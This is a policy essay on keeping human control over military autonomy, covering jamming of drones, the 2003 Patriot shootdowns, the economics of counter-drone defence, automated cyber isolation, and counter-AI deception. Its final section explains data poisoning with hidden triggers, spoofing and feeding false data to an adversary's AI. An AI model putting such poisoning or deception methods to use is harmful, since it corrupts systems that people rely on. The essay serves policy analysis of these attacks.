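In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that the moment before a strike is too late to look for human control. By then, they say, algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving the person who approves the strike to choose from whatever options remain.

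In essays for the Institute for National Strategic Studies, Annett and Giordano trace how human authority shifts as machines become more autonomous. The operator decides when software only sorts data, and still decides when it ranks options, although the ranking has already shaped the choice. When the machine carries out limited tasks, the operator supervises, and Annett and Giordano would enforce regular reviews because they consider passive monitoring insufficient. Once the machine selects and acts within a defined mission, people exercise authority by designing and authorising it. At the highest level of autonomy, they do so through testing before deployment and through doctrine, an armed force's official guidance on how to fight.

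Annett and Giordano call their solution Synthesized Command and Control, and they describe it with mathematics like that used in audio engineering. A(f) represents the machine's behaviour, separated into parts by how quickly each changes. The slow parts include the commander's intent and policy limits, and the fast parts are reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), sets how strongly each part counts. Applying it to A(f) gives S(f), the machine's actual behaviour. A commander near a town might turn down the fast reactions, much as a listener turns down the treble.

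This is a reasonable way to picture control as a matter of degree, but it suits the 500-metre rule badly. A commander who forbids a strike near a school wants the ban to hold, not to be weighed against other considerations. Annett and Giordano also mention structured constraints, which could include absolute bans, but they don't explain how to turn an order into a constraint or a weight. Their more ordinary suggestions, such as mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates and logs that investigators can audit, seem easier to put into practice.

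### Sheltering behind the limits

An enemy who works out the 500-metre rule can park a rocket launcher 450 metres from a school and jam the drones' radio links. The drones then cannot get the human approval they need before firing. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues more generally that opponents can exploit an autonomous system if they can predict its behaviour.

Enemies already hide near protected buildings when they face human pilots with strict rules of engagement, so the problem is not new. Commanders can keep the distances secret and change them often, but an enemy can guess that a hospital is a good place to hide without knowing the exact distance.

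In his August article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli considers a broader version of the objection, which is that if a weapon loses permissions whenever its data get worse, the enemy will jam continuously and create a sanctuary. He replies that leaving the weapon with full authority would not defeat the jamming and would only let it fire while less sure of what it was hitting. He would instead have the weapon go on navigating, tracking and relaying data in bad conditions. It might still attack some kinds of target if several independent sensors on board agreed. A drone watching the launcher could then strike after the launcher drove away from the school.

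He also wants weapons to lose permissions immediately and regain them slowly. One clean reading after thirty seconds of corrupted data should not restore permission to fire. Otherwise an enemy could influence when the weapon attacks by briefly letting a signal through.

However, slow recovery lets an enemy stop a drone from firing with brief, repeated jamming. If the drone needs twenty seconds of clean data before it can fire again, one second of jamming in every twenty can keep it from ever firing. Oktenli notes that intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming, so his rule may make it cheaper for an enemy to protect an area from drones. He would also let fresh operator input or independent corroboration restore a lost permission, which should help as long as the enemy can't block those too.

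The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June, would write limits on targets, area and time into law. It would also bar an uncrewed weapon with degraded communications from engaging any target that an operator had not already selected. Jamming would therefore stop drones from choosing new targets, even within the preset limits. Petraeus and Flanagan want nearly the opposite, since they value preset limits partly because machines can keep attacking within them after the link fails.

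The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft largely follows a different bill, according to Arms Control Today. The draft requires systems to allow human supervision and to include a means of intervention or termination. It is unclear how a drone flying without a communications link would meet these requirements.

### Cases nobody foresaw

Petraeus and Flanagan would tell the machine in advance what to do in conditions that the commander did not anticipate, but the machine first has to detect those conditions. For example, a field hospital may open after the commander has drawn the map. A tank's crew may surrender, or friendly troops may capture the tank and drive it home through the corridor.

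Current AI is often bad at this. Americans for Responsible Innovation explains that a model operating outside its training conditions may give wrong answers with high confidence, and nobody may notice in time. An instruction to stop when uncertain does not help in that case. Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing imagery, was originally trained on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When American analysts used it to track refugee movements in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, it was of little use until it was given images of Ukraine.

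Tighter limits reduce the damage. If a drone's permission to attack expires after thirty minutes, it can go on attacking for at most thirty minutes after a ceasefire begins, even if nobody can reach it. Deveraux suggests the Pentagon could forbid attacks on people and on wheeled vehicles, which are easy to confuse with civilian ones, or allow attacks only on distinctive targets such as air defences and tracked vehicles. He thinks the second option would make the weapons much less useful, and he would rather ban particular acts and leave the rest to commanders. He wants their staffs to complete a checklist for each mission, covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.

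This makes the proposal more persuasive in some places than in others. Warships in open ocean and radars far behind the front are targets a commander can describe well in advance. In a town where civilians and soldiers use the same roads, limits tight enough to be safe may allow the machine to do very little.

### When inaction loses

Missing a chance to strike a tank may be less serious than failing to shoot down an incoming missile, which could destroy a barracks. A safeguard that stops a base's guns from firing when they can't confirm their targets would help an attacker who jams the base's radar.

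Supporters of preset limits accept this and make exceptions. Americans for Responsible Innovation would exempt systems that intercept projectiles, and Oktenli would set different recovery rules for a short-range defence under saturation attack and a drone hunting near civilians. Automatic air defence, which many forces already use, is the easy case because the target is usually a missile or drone and the defender can mark out the space in advance.

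Ground fighting is a harder case. Suppose an infantry company is about to lose its position and the drones overhead have lost contact. If the drones default to inaction, many soldiers might die and the position might fall. Deveraux argues that a force can accept less certainty about targets when the enemy is overwhelming it, as it already does with artillery. A commander could therefore write a wider permission in advance for such an emergency. But the permission would take effect when information was at its worst, and an enemy who could fake the emergency might use it to make the drones fire on the wrong people.

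In cyber defence, acting may be a safer default than waiting, because people can often undo a mistake. An agent that disconnects a healthy server causes an outage that staff can fix, while one that waits may let an intruder reach the rest of the network. The choice is harder if the server supports a hospital or an air-defence battery.

### Training and doctrine

Setting limits in advance takes a lot of preparation. When Petraeus and Flanagan wrote in March 2026, the United States had no joint doctrine for formations of autonomous machines and had assigned no major command to write one. Arms Control Today reports that the Senate draft would give that task to a new robotics and autonomous systems command. The Autonomous Warfare Command that the Pentagon is already preparing might take it on sooner.

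Revising core doctrine normally takes at least 15 months, according to Petraeus and Flanagan, while Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks. They propose letting theatre commanders issue provisional guidance that units could test and correct, and stationing the people who develop new concepts alongside those units. The Cove has already published five draft procedures for AI targeting that Australian units could adapt while they wait for formal doctrine.

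Doctrine also has to specify who may give permission. Deveraux warns against reserving that authority for the secretary or the most senior commanders, because doing so would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon and limit its use. He would let a division or joint task force authorize the most controversial weapons, such as those that hunt deep in enemy territory, and let brigades or even battalions authorize the others. If a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful attack, he thinks the Pentagon should accept that as the "appropriate" human judgment its policy requires. That would make the term much clearer, but it would rely heavily on the quality of the certification.

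Deveraux wants operators to earn a formal qualification through coursework and evaluated simulated missions, as the Army's joint fires observers do. Petraeus and Flanagan would teach commanders to direct programmers, plan for lost communications and understand how machines behave when sensors fail. Another Patriot accident in 2003 suggests why such training is needed. After the Tornado shootdown, the Army began keeping launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a tactical director then ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare, and the system automatically engaged a friendly aircraft. He either did not know the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure.

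The machines need similar testing. In his August article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli asks testers to attack a weapon with jamming and decoys and record what it is permitted to do at each moment, as well as whether it recognises its targets. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's operational test office check autonomous systems against adaptive opponents and would create a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

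Allies would have to compare their limits as well. Oktenli argues in *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* that allied machines need compatible authority so that an adversary cannot exploit the differences. If one army requires human confirmation for strikes within 500 metres of a school and its neighbour requires it within a kilometre, an enemy commander who knows both rules will put his headquarters 700 metres from a school in the neighbour's sector.

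## The case for limiting automatic response to defence

Militaries could let machines act alone only against an attack already under way, which is a simpler limit than marking many zones on a map. Guns may shoot down an incoming drone, and security software may cut off an infected computer, without human approval, but a person still approves every strike on the enemy. A force that follows this rule can respond quickly when delay would do it the most harm, however loosely its opponent supervises its own machines. American policy already comes close to this rule by exempting supervised defences that fire at objects and not at people.

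The rule works only if machines can recognise an attack and people can agree on what counts as defence. Air defence crews have been using machines to help recognise attacks for decades, sometimes with bad results.

### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Phalanx is a 20 mm gun with its own radar that protects a ship at very short range. In automatic mode it searches for fast objects heading for the ship, tracks them and opens fire. The crew switches it on, watches it, and can stop it from firing. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a Houthi cruise missile that got past a US destroyer's outer defences in the Red Sea before the ship's short-range gun destroyed it less than a mile away. At 900 km/h, a missile covers a mile in about six seconds.

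Aegis connects a warship's radar to its missiles and guns. The crew can approve each engagement, or enter criteria such as speed, height and course and let the system engage whatever matches them. The commander of the destroyer *Carney* said that many of its engagements in the Red Sea took 9 to 20 seconds.

Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based air defence missile, also has a semi-automatic mode, which keeps an operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, which puts the operator on the loop. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an Army psychologist.

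Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else at that altitude could be confused with a warhead, and in a nuclear war Safeguard's owners would have tolerated mistakes. Patriot works much lower, among friendly jets. Its automatic mode also gave operators few points where they could change one decision and leave the rest to the machine. The Army at first told crews not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. It later cut training and used less experienced crews.

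### The friendly-fire incidents of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes.

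The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The inquiry thought they should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder did not answer the battery's coded request for identification because of a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery could also have used a simpler code shared by all coalition aircraft, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

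The crew decided to launch, and its rules of engagement allowed it to. It had about a minute to decide, according to the inquiry, though Americans for Responsible Innovation says it had ten seconds or less. A five-second minimum for human decisions would have made no difference. FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They had learned to fire early and trust the system, but if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

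The Patriot that shot down the Navy F/A-18 in April was responding to a false ballistic missile track caused by radar interference. The order to ready the launchers, described earlier, automatically released an interceptor. As it neared the supposed missile, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, which found the jet instead, and the pilot was killed. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

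In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy battery. The battery had been tracking the aircraft by mistake, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

Patriot nevertheless did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that crews had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every such missile. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

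With so many friendly aircraft, even an excellent classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose Patriot units observed friendly aircraft two million times and the software misclassified one observation in 200,000 as a missile. It would be right 99.9995% of the time but still produce ten false alarms, against nine real missiles. A crew that fired at every alarm would be wrong more often than right. If the enemy had launched 900 missiles, the same ten errors would be about 1% of all alarms, and trusting the software would make much more sense. The board likewise thought that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but suited this war poorly.

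### What changed and what did not

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls when Patriot units may fire, forbade them to engage anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile can arrive before the approval does. No more missiles came, so this was never tested. Similar restrictions still applied when he wrote in 2017.

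The Army added checks on engagement decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. In tests of later software, crews kept making mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. He still supports automatic operation against a saturation attack, where operators who distrust the machine too much may hold it back until it is too late.

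*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces such accidents to the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors write it to specifications fixed at the start, and soldiers first try it when redesigning it has become too expensive. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

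Faulty software can also stop a defence from firing when it should. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because of a timing error that grew the longer the battery's computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a repair, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding also examines the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew was using Aegis when it shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board in 1988. The captain himself decided to fire, so human approval did not prevent the worst of these accidents.

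This record supports automatic fire where nearly everything approaching fast is hostile, such as around a lone warship under missile attack, but much less so beside a busy coalition airfield. A commander could therefore switch automatic fire on or off depending on what is in the sky, as long as the crew knows which mode is active.

### Fighting drones by hand

Between October 2023 and February 2024, Iran-backed militias repeatedly attacked American bases in the Middle East. One Army brigade shot down 93 of about 115 drones aimed at the eight bases it defended. Its soldiers took 30 seconds to two minutes to detect, identify and engage each drone by hand. Pettyjohn and Campbell note that most of these soldiers were not air defence specialists. Firing an interceptor could take up to 14 menu selections and clicks on software from the 1990s.

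This is good evidence that people can defend a base against a few drones. Most came alone or in pairs, and the largest attack the brigade faced was five drones arriving 15 minutes apart. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect the brigade's process of handling drones one at a time to fail against larger attacks.

Better radar gave the soldiers more time to respond, which reduced the need for automation. Most of the bases' radars could detect drones about 6 km away, a distance a Shahed-136 covers in two minutes. At Al-Asad Airbase in Iraq, which is on flat land and had a radar that could detect drones three times as far away, soldiers intercepted 39 drones in a row. A force that wants to keep people in the loop could therefore start by buying longer-range radars.

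Soldiers also saved time by lowering the standard of proof. Their procedures originally required them to identify a drone by its appearance or electronic signals, and a drone hit a base in Syria while its defenders were trying to do so. The brigade switched to judging objects by position, course, height and speed, which worked. The Patriot computer had used similar evidence when it mistook a Tornado for a missile, but the method was safer here because the soldiers knew where American aircraft were supposed to fly. The militants learned these routes too and sent drones along the corridors that American aircraft used for landing. The Defense Science Board had recommended such corridors after 2003 to protect returning pilots.

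People can also fail to react at all. On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. The radar had detected it, but the crew dismissed the signal as too far away, too slow, or possibly birds or trash. An automatic system might have fired, or its designers might have set it to ignore slow objects because they could be birds or trash.

### Defence in layers

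Pettyjohn and Campbell find that no single weapon stops every drone, so they recommend layering several kinds. Fighters and long-range missiles can hit drones hundreds of kilometres away. Closer in, a defender can use guided rockets, small interceptor missiles and drones that ram other drones. One recent example is Merops, an AI-powered system shown at a NATO live-fire demonstration in Poland in November 2025 (pictured in Steckler 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*). Guns cover the last kilometre or two.

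Jammers cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot or disturb its satellite navigation. They are among the best defences against commercial drones, but they have little effect on a drone that needs neither. The Iranian-made drones fired at American bases flew preset routes by inertial navigation, so jamming did not affect them. An opponent that lets its drones choose targets without a pilot therefore makes jamming less effective, and the defender's other layers have to stop more drones.

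Lasers cost little per shot, but each must stay on one drone long enough to damage it before moving to the next, and dust or humidity weakens the beam. Soldiers who received four lasers in the Middle East in 2024 found them cumbersome and ineffective. High-power microwave weapons can disable many small drones at once by damaging their electronics. Pettyjohn and Campbell want them as a last layer of defence because their range is only a few kilometres and they can damage friendly equipment. The Pentagon spent $3.3 billion on lasers and microwaves over ten years without fully deploying any.

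Some drones will get through anyway. Nets, bunkers and hangars reduce the damage, and decoys draw some attacks away from real equipment. Spreading forces out limits what one attack can destroy, but more sites then need their own defences. The brigade in the Middle East had to move scarce interceptors between its eight bases almost daily.

To see why layers help, suppose 100 drones attack a base with three layers of defence, each of which stops 70% of the drones that reach it. On average, 30 drones get through the outer layer, 9 get through the middle layer, and 2.7 get through the inner layer.

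That calculation assumes the layers fail independently. In practice all three may depend on one radar, and if jamming or a software error blinds it, all 100 drones may get through. If this happens in one attack out of ten, the average number that get through rises from 2.7 to 12.4. Adding a fourth layer that uses the same radar would reduce the average only to 10.7. The defender would do better to buy a second, different sensor, or shelters that work whether or not anyone detects the drones.

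Shared software creates the same weakness as a shared radar, since every layer would ignore a drone that the software mistook for a bird. The drones may also search for such weaknesses. Pettyjohn told The Cipher Brief that a swarm could coordinate without human involvement, sending some drones to draw fire so that others can get through.

### The price of each interception

| Weapon | Cost per round, in 2025 dollars |
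|---|---|
| 20 mm gun | $80 |
| APKWS II guided rocket | $24,900 |
| Coyote interceptor | $126,500 |
| Stinger missile | $480,000 |
| Patriot PAC-3 missile | $4,187,000 |
| SM-6 naval missile | $5,950,000 |

Pettyjohn and Campbell list a Shahed-136 at an estimated $20,000 to $50,000 and a small commercial drone at about $2,000, so a defender who fires missiles at drones usually spends far more than the attacker. The US Navy used more than a billion dollars' worth of interceptors in the Red Sea, including 80 SM-6s. Its leaders defended the spending by saying that a ship and its crew matter more than the price of a missile. That is fair for any one shot, but the Houthis were trying to exhaust the fleet's supply, and the Navy secretary called the remaining stocks "dangerously low".

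The cost of the defence depends heavily on the order of the layers. Suppose the base in the example fires Coyotes first, then guided rockets, then guns, whose three-second bursts use about 200 rounds and cost $16,000 per burst. If each layer takes one shot at each drone that reaches it, the base fires 100 Coyotes, 30 rockets and 9 bursts, at a total cost of about $13.5 million. If the guns fire first and the Coyotes last, the total falls to $3.5 million for the same number of interceptions. A hundred Shaheds would cost the attacker between $2 million and $5 million.

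Ukraine similarly sends gun trucks out first and saves its best missiles for what gets past them. The US Navy instead fires its longest-range weapon first, because that leaves time to try again. Putting guns first means placing them far enough forward that the other layers still have time to fire. It also takes many guns, since one gun would need at least five minutes to fire a hundred three-second bursts.

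Cheap, short-range weapons increase the pressure to automate. A missile that intercepts a drone 100 km away leaves a person time to think, while a gun with a range of a kilometre or two leaves only seconds.

Pettyjohn and Campbell tested defences against larger attacks in a tabletop exercise about a war over Taiwan, in which three teams of American planners faced scripted Chinese attacks, including a swarm of about 220 small drones. The Marines on the small Japanese island of Yonaguni had ample defences against the two easier attacks. On Mindanao in the Philippines, where the air bases were about 160 km apart, there were too few defences to cover them all. Because the attacks were scripted, the exercise is better evidence of shortages than of how many drones would get through. Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that American forces need AI to sort targets and assign weapons to them. A force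 could use AI this way and still have a person approve targets in groups, at least until the groups became too large to judge.

### The counter-drone directive

In February 2026 Pettyjohn and Campbell still saw critical gaps in detection, response time and affordable interception, according to Small Wars Journal's *CNAS Insights* (2026). The Pentagon's main response since then is a directive that Hegseth signed on 28 September and released on 2 October. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it speeds up approvals for radio frequencies, weapon safety reviews and software. Officials must cut the time needed to clear tested software for use on military networks from months to days or weeks, and treat any delay in handling a counter-drone request as an operational risk.

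Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November, in which he tells officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The corrections mainly concern which lawyers handle the reviews.

The directive, as Vincent describes it, removes delays in giving soldiers equipment and permission to use it. It does not address whether a person must approve each shot. Faster approval would help bases that have been waiting for equipment, but the Army's experience in the Middle East is a reason to keep tests demanding. New counter-drone weapons that had easily beaten imitation drones in the United States all failed against real Iranian-made ones, and soldiers fell back on established weapons. An official who must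 report every delay as a risk of inaction has less reason to ask for a harder test. If officials also recorded the risks of acting, such as a jammer near an airport or a gun that cannot recognise a friendly helicopter, commanders could compare the two more fairly.

### Defending networks

A network's defenders also have little time, though how little is hard to measure. The industry tracker cited earlier measures the time until the first observed attack on a flaw, so it shows how soon the fastest attacker moves, and a typical network may have longer. It also doesn't show how many flaws attackers never use.

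The AI laboratories' own results are more direct evidence that flaws have become easier to find. The Cipher Brief cites Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that found a previously unknown flaw in the widely used SQLite database in 2024. Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, many of which expert reviewers had missed for decades. Anthropic's Mythos preview model could find unknown flaws and exploit them with little or no human help. Defenders can use the same abilities, but they must patch every vulnerable machine, because an attacker can exploit any one they miss.

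Governments have reached a similar view. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that they expected frontier AI models to fundamentally reshape cyber operations within months, according to Oktenli's summary for the Modern War Institute. The warning followed a controlled evaluation in which a model combined several security flaws to move through simulated company networks. Real networks may be better or worse defended than the simulated ones.

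One response is automated patching, in which an AI system scans a program for flaws, then writes and tests a repair. At present, the system usually sends the repair to a person for approval. Letting it install the repair itself would remove that wait. A cautious version would install the repair on a few machines first, watch for failures, and then either continue or restore the old software.

The gradual start is important because a bad repair can do as much damage as an intruder. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and staff had to fix many of them by hand. But waiting is also risky. At Dhahran, specialists had already written the repair that the Patriot battery needed, but the battery had not yet received it.

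Isolation is faster still. When a computer behaves as if an intruder controls it, security software cuts it off from the network and leaves staff to investigate. Suppose a base has 10,000 computers and the software wrongly isolates ten a day, each for an hour. That is a bearable nuisance. Now suppose an intruder gets in at midnight and can take over 20 more computers every hour. If nobody may isolate anything until staff arrive at eight, the intruder could have taken over 160 more by then. With these numbers, one such night could easily do more harm than months of false alarms.

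An attacker who knows that the software isolates machines automatically can try to make it isolate the wrong ones. Making a few air-defence computers look infected just before a drone attack might cause the software to disconnect them. The base could prevent this by listing machines that the software may not isolate without permission and by capping how many it may isolate in an hour. Both measures could let an intruder stay connected for longer, so the list should be short.

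### The reversible-action rule

These examples suggest a rule that a machine may act alone when people can undo the result. Oktenli's proposal to tie a machine's freedom to the stakes, described earlier, rests on the same idea. The Cipher Brief adds that an action's containment and the breadth of its effects also matter. Disconnecting a whole headquarters is as reversible as disconnecting one laptop, but it could stop the defence of a city for an hour.

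Time also affects what people can undo. Staff can reconnect an air-defence server in ten minutes, but this won't bring back any soldiers killed while it was off. A useful version of the rule would therefore take into account what could happen before anyone restores the system.

A rule that lets machines take only reversible actions would not separate defence from attack. Shooting down an incoming missile is defensive but irreversible, so a strict version of the rule would forbid the clearest case for automatic fire. Briefly jamming an enemy's radar to help one's own bombers is offensive but reversible, so the rule might let a machine do it alone. A force could combine the two limits by letting machines take reversible actions on its own networks and equipment, and irreversible ones only against uncrewed objects that are about to hit something. That exception depends on identifying the object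 correctly, and in the Tornado case the computer classified a jet with two people in it as an uncrewed missile.

### Where defence ends

Weapons that protect a base often reach well beyond it. An interceptor with a range of 40 km, placed 10 km behind a border, can destroy an aircraft 30 km inside the neighbouring country. If it fires automatically at anything that resembles an attack, it may hit a training flight that was going to turn around. The defender could allow automatic fire only after an object crosses the border. For a drone flying towards the battery at 150 km/h, this would cut the time available to fire from 16 minutes to four. For a missile at 900 km/h, it would leave only 40 seconds.

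Artillery is a harder case. Radar can track a shell back to the gun that fired it, so a computer could shoot back within seconds. Suppose the radar needs 10 seconds to locate the gun and the return shells take 40 seconds to land. An officer then has 70 seconds to check the map for a school and approve the shot if the enemy crew drives off two minutes after firing, but only 10 seconds if it leaves after one minute. The case for automatic return fire is strongest against the quickest crews, but shells that arrive late land on an empty position or on whoever has since walked into it. Return fire also kills people, which puts it outside the American exemption. Guns like the land-based Phalanx can instead shoot down some incoming shells, which gives the officer more time.

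A defender may also want to destroy drones before they take off. The United States and Britain began striking Houthi drones and missiles on the ground in Yemen in January 2024. The United States greatly expanded the strikes in March 2025, and within a month its regional command reported 55% fewer drone attacks and 69% fewer ballistic missile launches. Pettyjohn and Campbell credit this campaign with helping to bring about the ceasefire that May, and they doubt that even a skilful defence can withstand a long war against cheap weapons. A military that limits automatic action to defence can still run such a campaign, but a person has to approve each strike. That is easier for a storage site that will still be there tomorrow than for a launcher about to drive away.

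So the rule solves only part of the first brigade's problem at the river. Automatic guns can protect its headquarters, but its attack drones still turn back when the enemy jams them, and the second brigade can keep launching. An army that can act at machine speed only in defence has to withstand repeated attacks until its slower strikes take effect.

The American exemption for defending deployed drones is especially hard to limit to defence. An attack drone deep in enemy territory that shoots down an interceptor chasing it is defending itself, but it needs to do so only because it went there to attack. If it could also fire at the radar guiding the interceptor, the exemption would begin to cover an ordinary air offensive. The ban on targeting people would usually prevent this, since most radars have crews, but it would protect fewer radars as armies automate them.

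In cyber operations, ownership gives a clearer boundary. A defender may block an intruder's connection at its own firewall, delete the intruder's software from its own machines and change its own passwords. Breaking into the computer that the attack came from crosses that boundary, even if the purpose is to stop the attack. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so that machine may belong to a hospital in a neutral country. The defender doesn't know what else the machine runs and has no backup of it, so can't promise to undo any damage.

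An automatic counterattack would not stop intruders from coming back, although some defenders will still want one because a blocked intruder can return from another address within seconds. Disabling one hijacked computer leaves the attacker free to use the next. People would have to find the attacker's own systems and decide whether disabling them is worth the risk, and an automatic block at the firewall can protect the network while they work.

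## The case for deceiving and disrupting the adversary's AI

Counter-AI would make the attacking machines miss, stall or strike decoys, whereas automatic defences have to stop one attack after another. Its supporters think they can exploit weak oversight, because if nobody checks a target before the machine strikes it, a defender only has to fool the machine.

Suppose the second brigade at the river sends its forty drones to search an area with ten real rocket launchers and ninety plywood ones, and the drones can't tell them apart. If each drone attacks a different object, they destroy four real launchers on average. If the crews could check each picture first and recognise half of the fakes, the drones would choose among 55 objects and destroy about seven, or about three more than without checking. A defender who jams the radio link stops the crews from checking, so decoys and jamming work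 better together.

Deceiving and disrupting an adversary's AI appeals most to forces that cannot outspend their rivals. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence website, argues that Australia is too far behind China and the United States to compete in building military AI and should specialise in breaking adversaries' systems instead.

### Fooling people and fooling machines

Western deception has traditionally aimed at people. In *The Future of Deception in War*, Ryan and Singer (2025) explain that American doctrine normally treats the enemy's sensors as a channel for getting false information to a commander, who is the real target. When a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, a sensor's mistake leads directly to a strike, with no commander in between. Ryan and Singer expect deceivers to target algorithms as well as people from now on.

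A 1981 CIA research project, which the US Army later drew on for its doctrine, found that deception gets harder as the victim gains more channels of information. A drone with only a camera should therefore be easier to fool than one that also senses heat. An unsupervised drone should also be easier to fool than a supervised one, because it lacks the information a person could add, such as that the enemy moved its launchers last night.

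But people are easy to fool too, and most of Ryan and Singer's examples from Ukraine involve fooling them. Before an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped speakers behind Russian lines to play recorded voices. Dozens of robotic ground vehicles then attacked elsewhere and took part of a trench. Earlier that year, Ukraine massed troops in its Sumy region as if to defend it, then used them to invade Kursk. Russia sends dozens of decoy drones on most nights to overload Ukraine's air defences and confuse the people running them. Both armies still surprise each other despite having many sensors and humans in the loop.

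Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, challenges the premise more directly. Her study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, drew on interviews and an expert workshop. The experts judged people to be the most vulnerable part of a military AI system, followed by data and algorithms, and then computing power. People fall for phishing, trust familiar patterns and lose skills they no longer practise. This is expert opinion about whole systems, including the staff who build and maintain them, so it doesn't settle whether a person who checks targets makes a drone harder to fool. It does suggest that an adversary who removes that person still leaves many others for a deceiver to target.

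### How each measure works

Physical decoys copy a real target's signature, meaning the shape, heat, noise, radar reflection or radio emissions that sensors use to recognise it. Camouflage and special coatings alter the real target's signature. For both, the defender needs to know which sensors the enemy uses. A painted plywood launcher may fool a camera, but a thermal sensor will show that it has no warm engine. Decoys are also one layer of an air defence, and they work whether or not the attacker uses AI.

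Jamming drowns a signal in noise, while spoofing replaces it with a false one, for example to make a drone miscalculate its position. Kunertova notes that both depend on range, power and detailed knowledge of the enemy's signals. Neither is very effective against drones that navigate without outside signals, such as those that compare the ground below with stored satellite images. Jamming can still break up a swarm whose members must communicate with each other.

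False data in live feeds works best against planning software, which merges reports from many sources. A defender can transmit the radio traffic of a battalion that isn't there, or flood the software with reports it cannot classify. Either method requires access to a source that the software treats as reliable. The defender may also have trouble finding out whether the software accepted the false data, and the CIA project described such feedback as important to success.

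Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data before the fighting starts. The attacker mislabels examples, or adds examples that train the model to misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears. The attacker needs access to the data early enough, and the developers must train on it without noticing. Poisoning makes errors more likely. For example, it might reduce the share of American vehicles a model recognises from 95% to 80%.

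A military can attack the hardware behind an adversary's AI by cutting a data centre's power or cooling, or by using microwave weapons on drones. It can also interrupt the flow of data by severing cables and disabling satellites. Attacks on data centres, cables and satellites are suited to software that runs remotely, but do little against a drone that carries its own chip, like the one that flew into Zaporizhzhia. Microwave weapons can work against such a drone if they are close by.

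### China's training for counter-AI warfare

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) trains for this, calling it "counter-AI warfare". Singer and Graham's November 2025 Defense One article, *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. Red's commander had scattered decoy guns and fake unit signatures across the range. The Blue Force, which plays the enemy, used sensors and AI-assisted targeting that selected the decoys. Blue's fire seemed to destroy Red's artillery in waves, but it revealed the positions of Blue's guns to Red. When Blue began moving its guns to avoid return fire, exercise control halted the fight and revealed that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units.

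The outcome supports the idea that an enemy can trap forces that use AI-assisted targeting, and that the trap can do more harm than making them waste ammunition. It provides little evidence about oversight. Blue's AI assisted human gunners, and Singer and Graham don't report that anyone let it fire alone. The PLA also didn't repeat the exercise with more careful human checks, which would have been the useful comparison.

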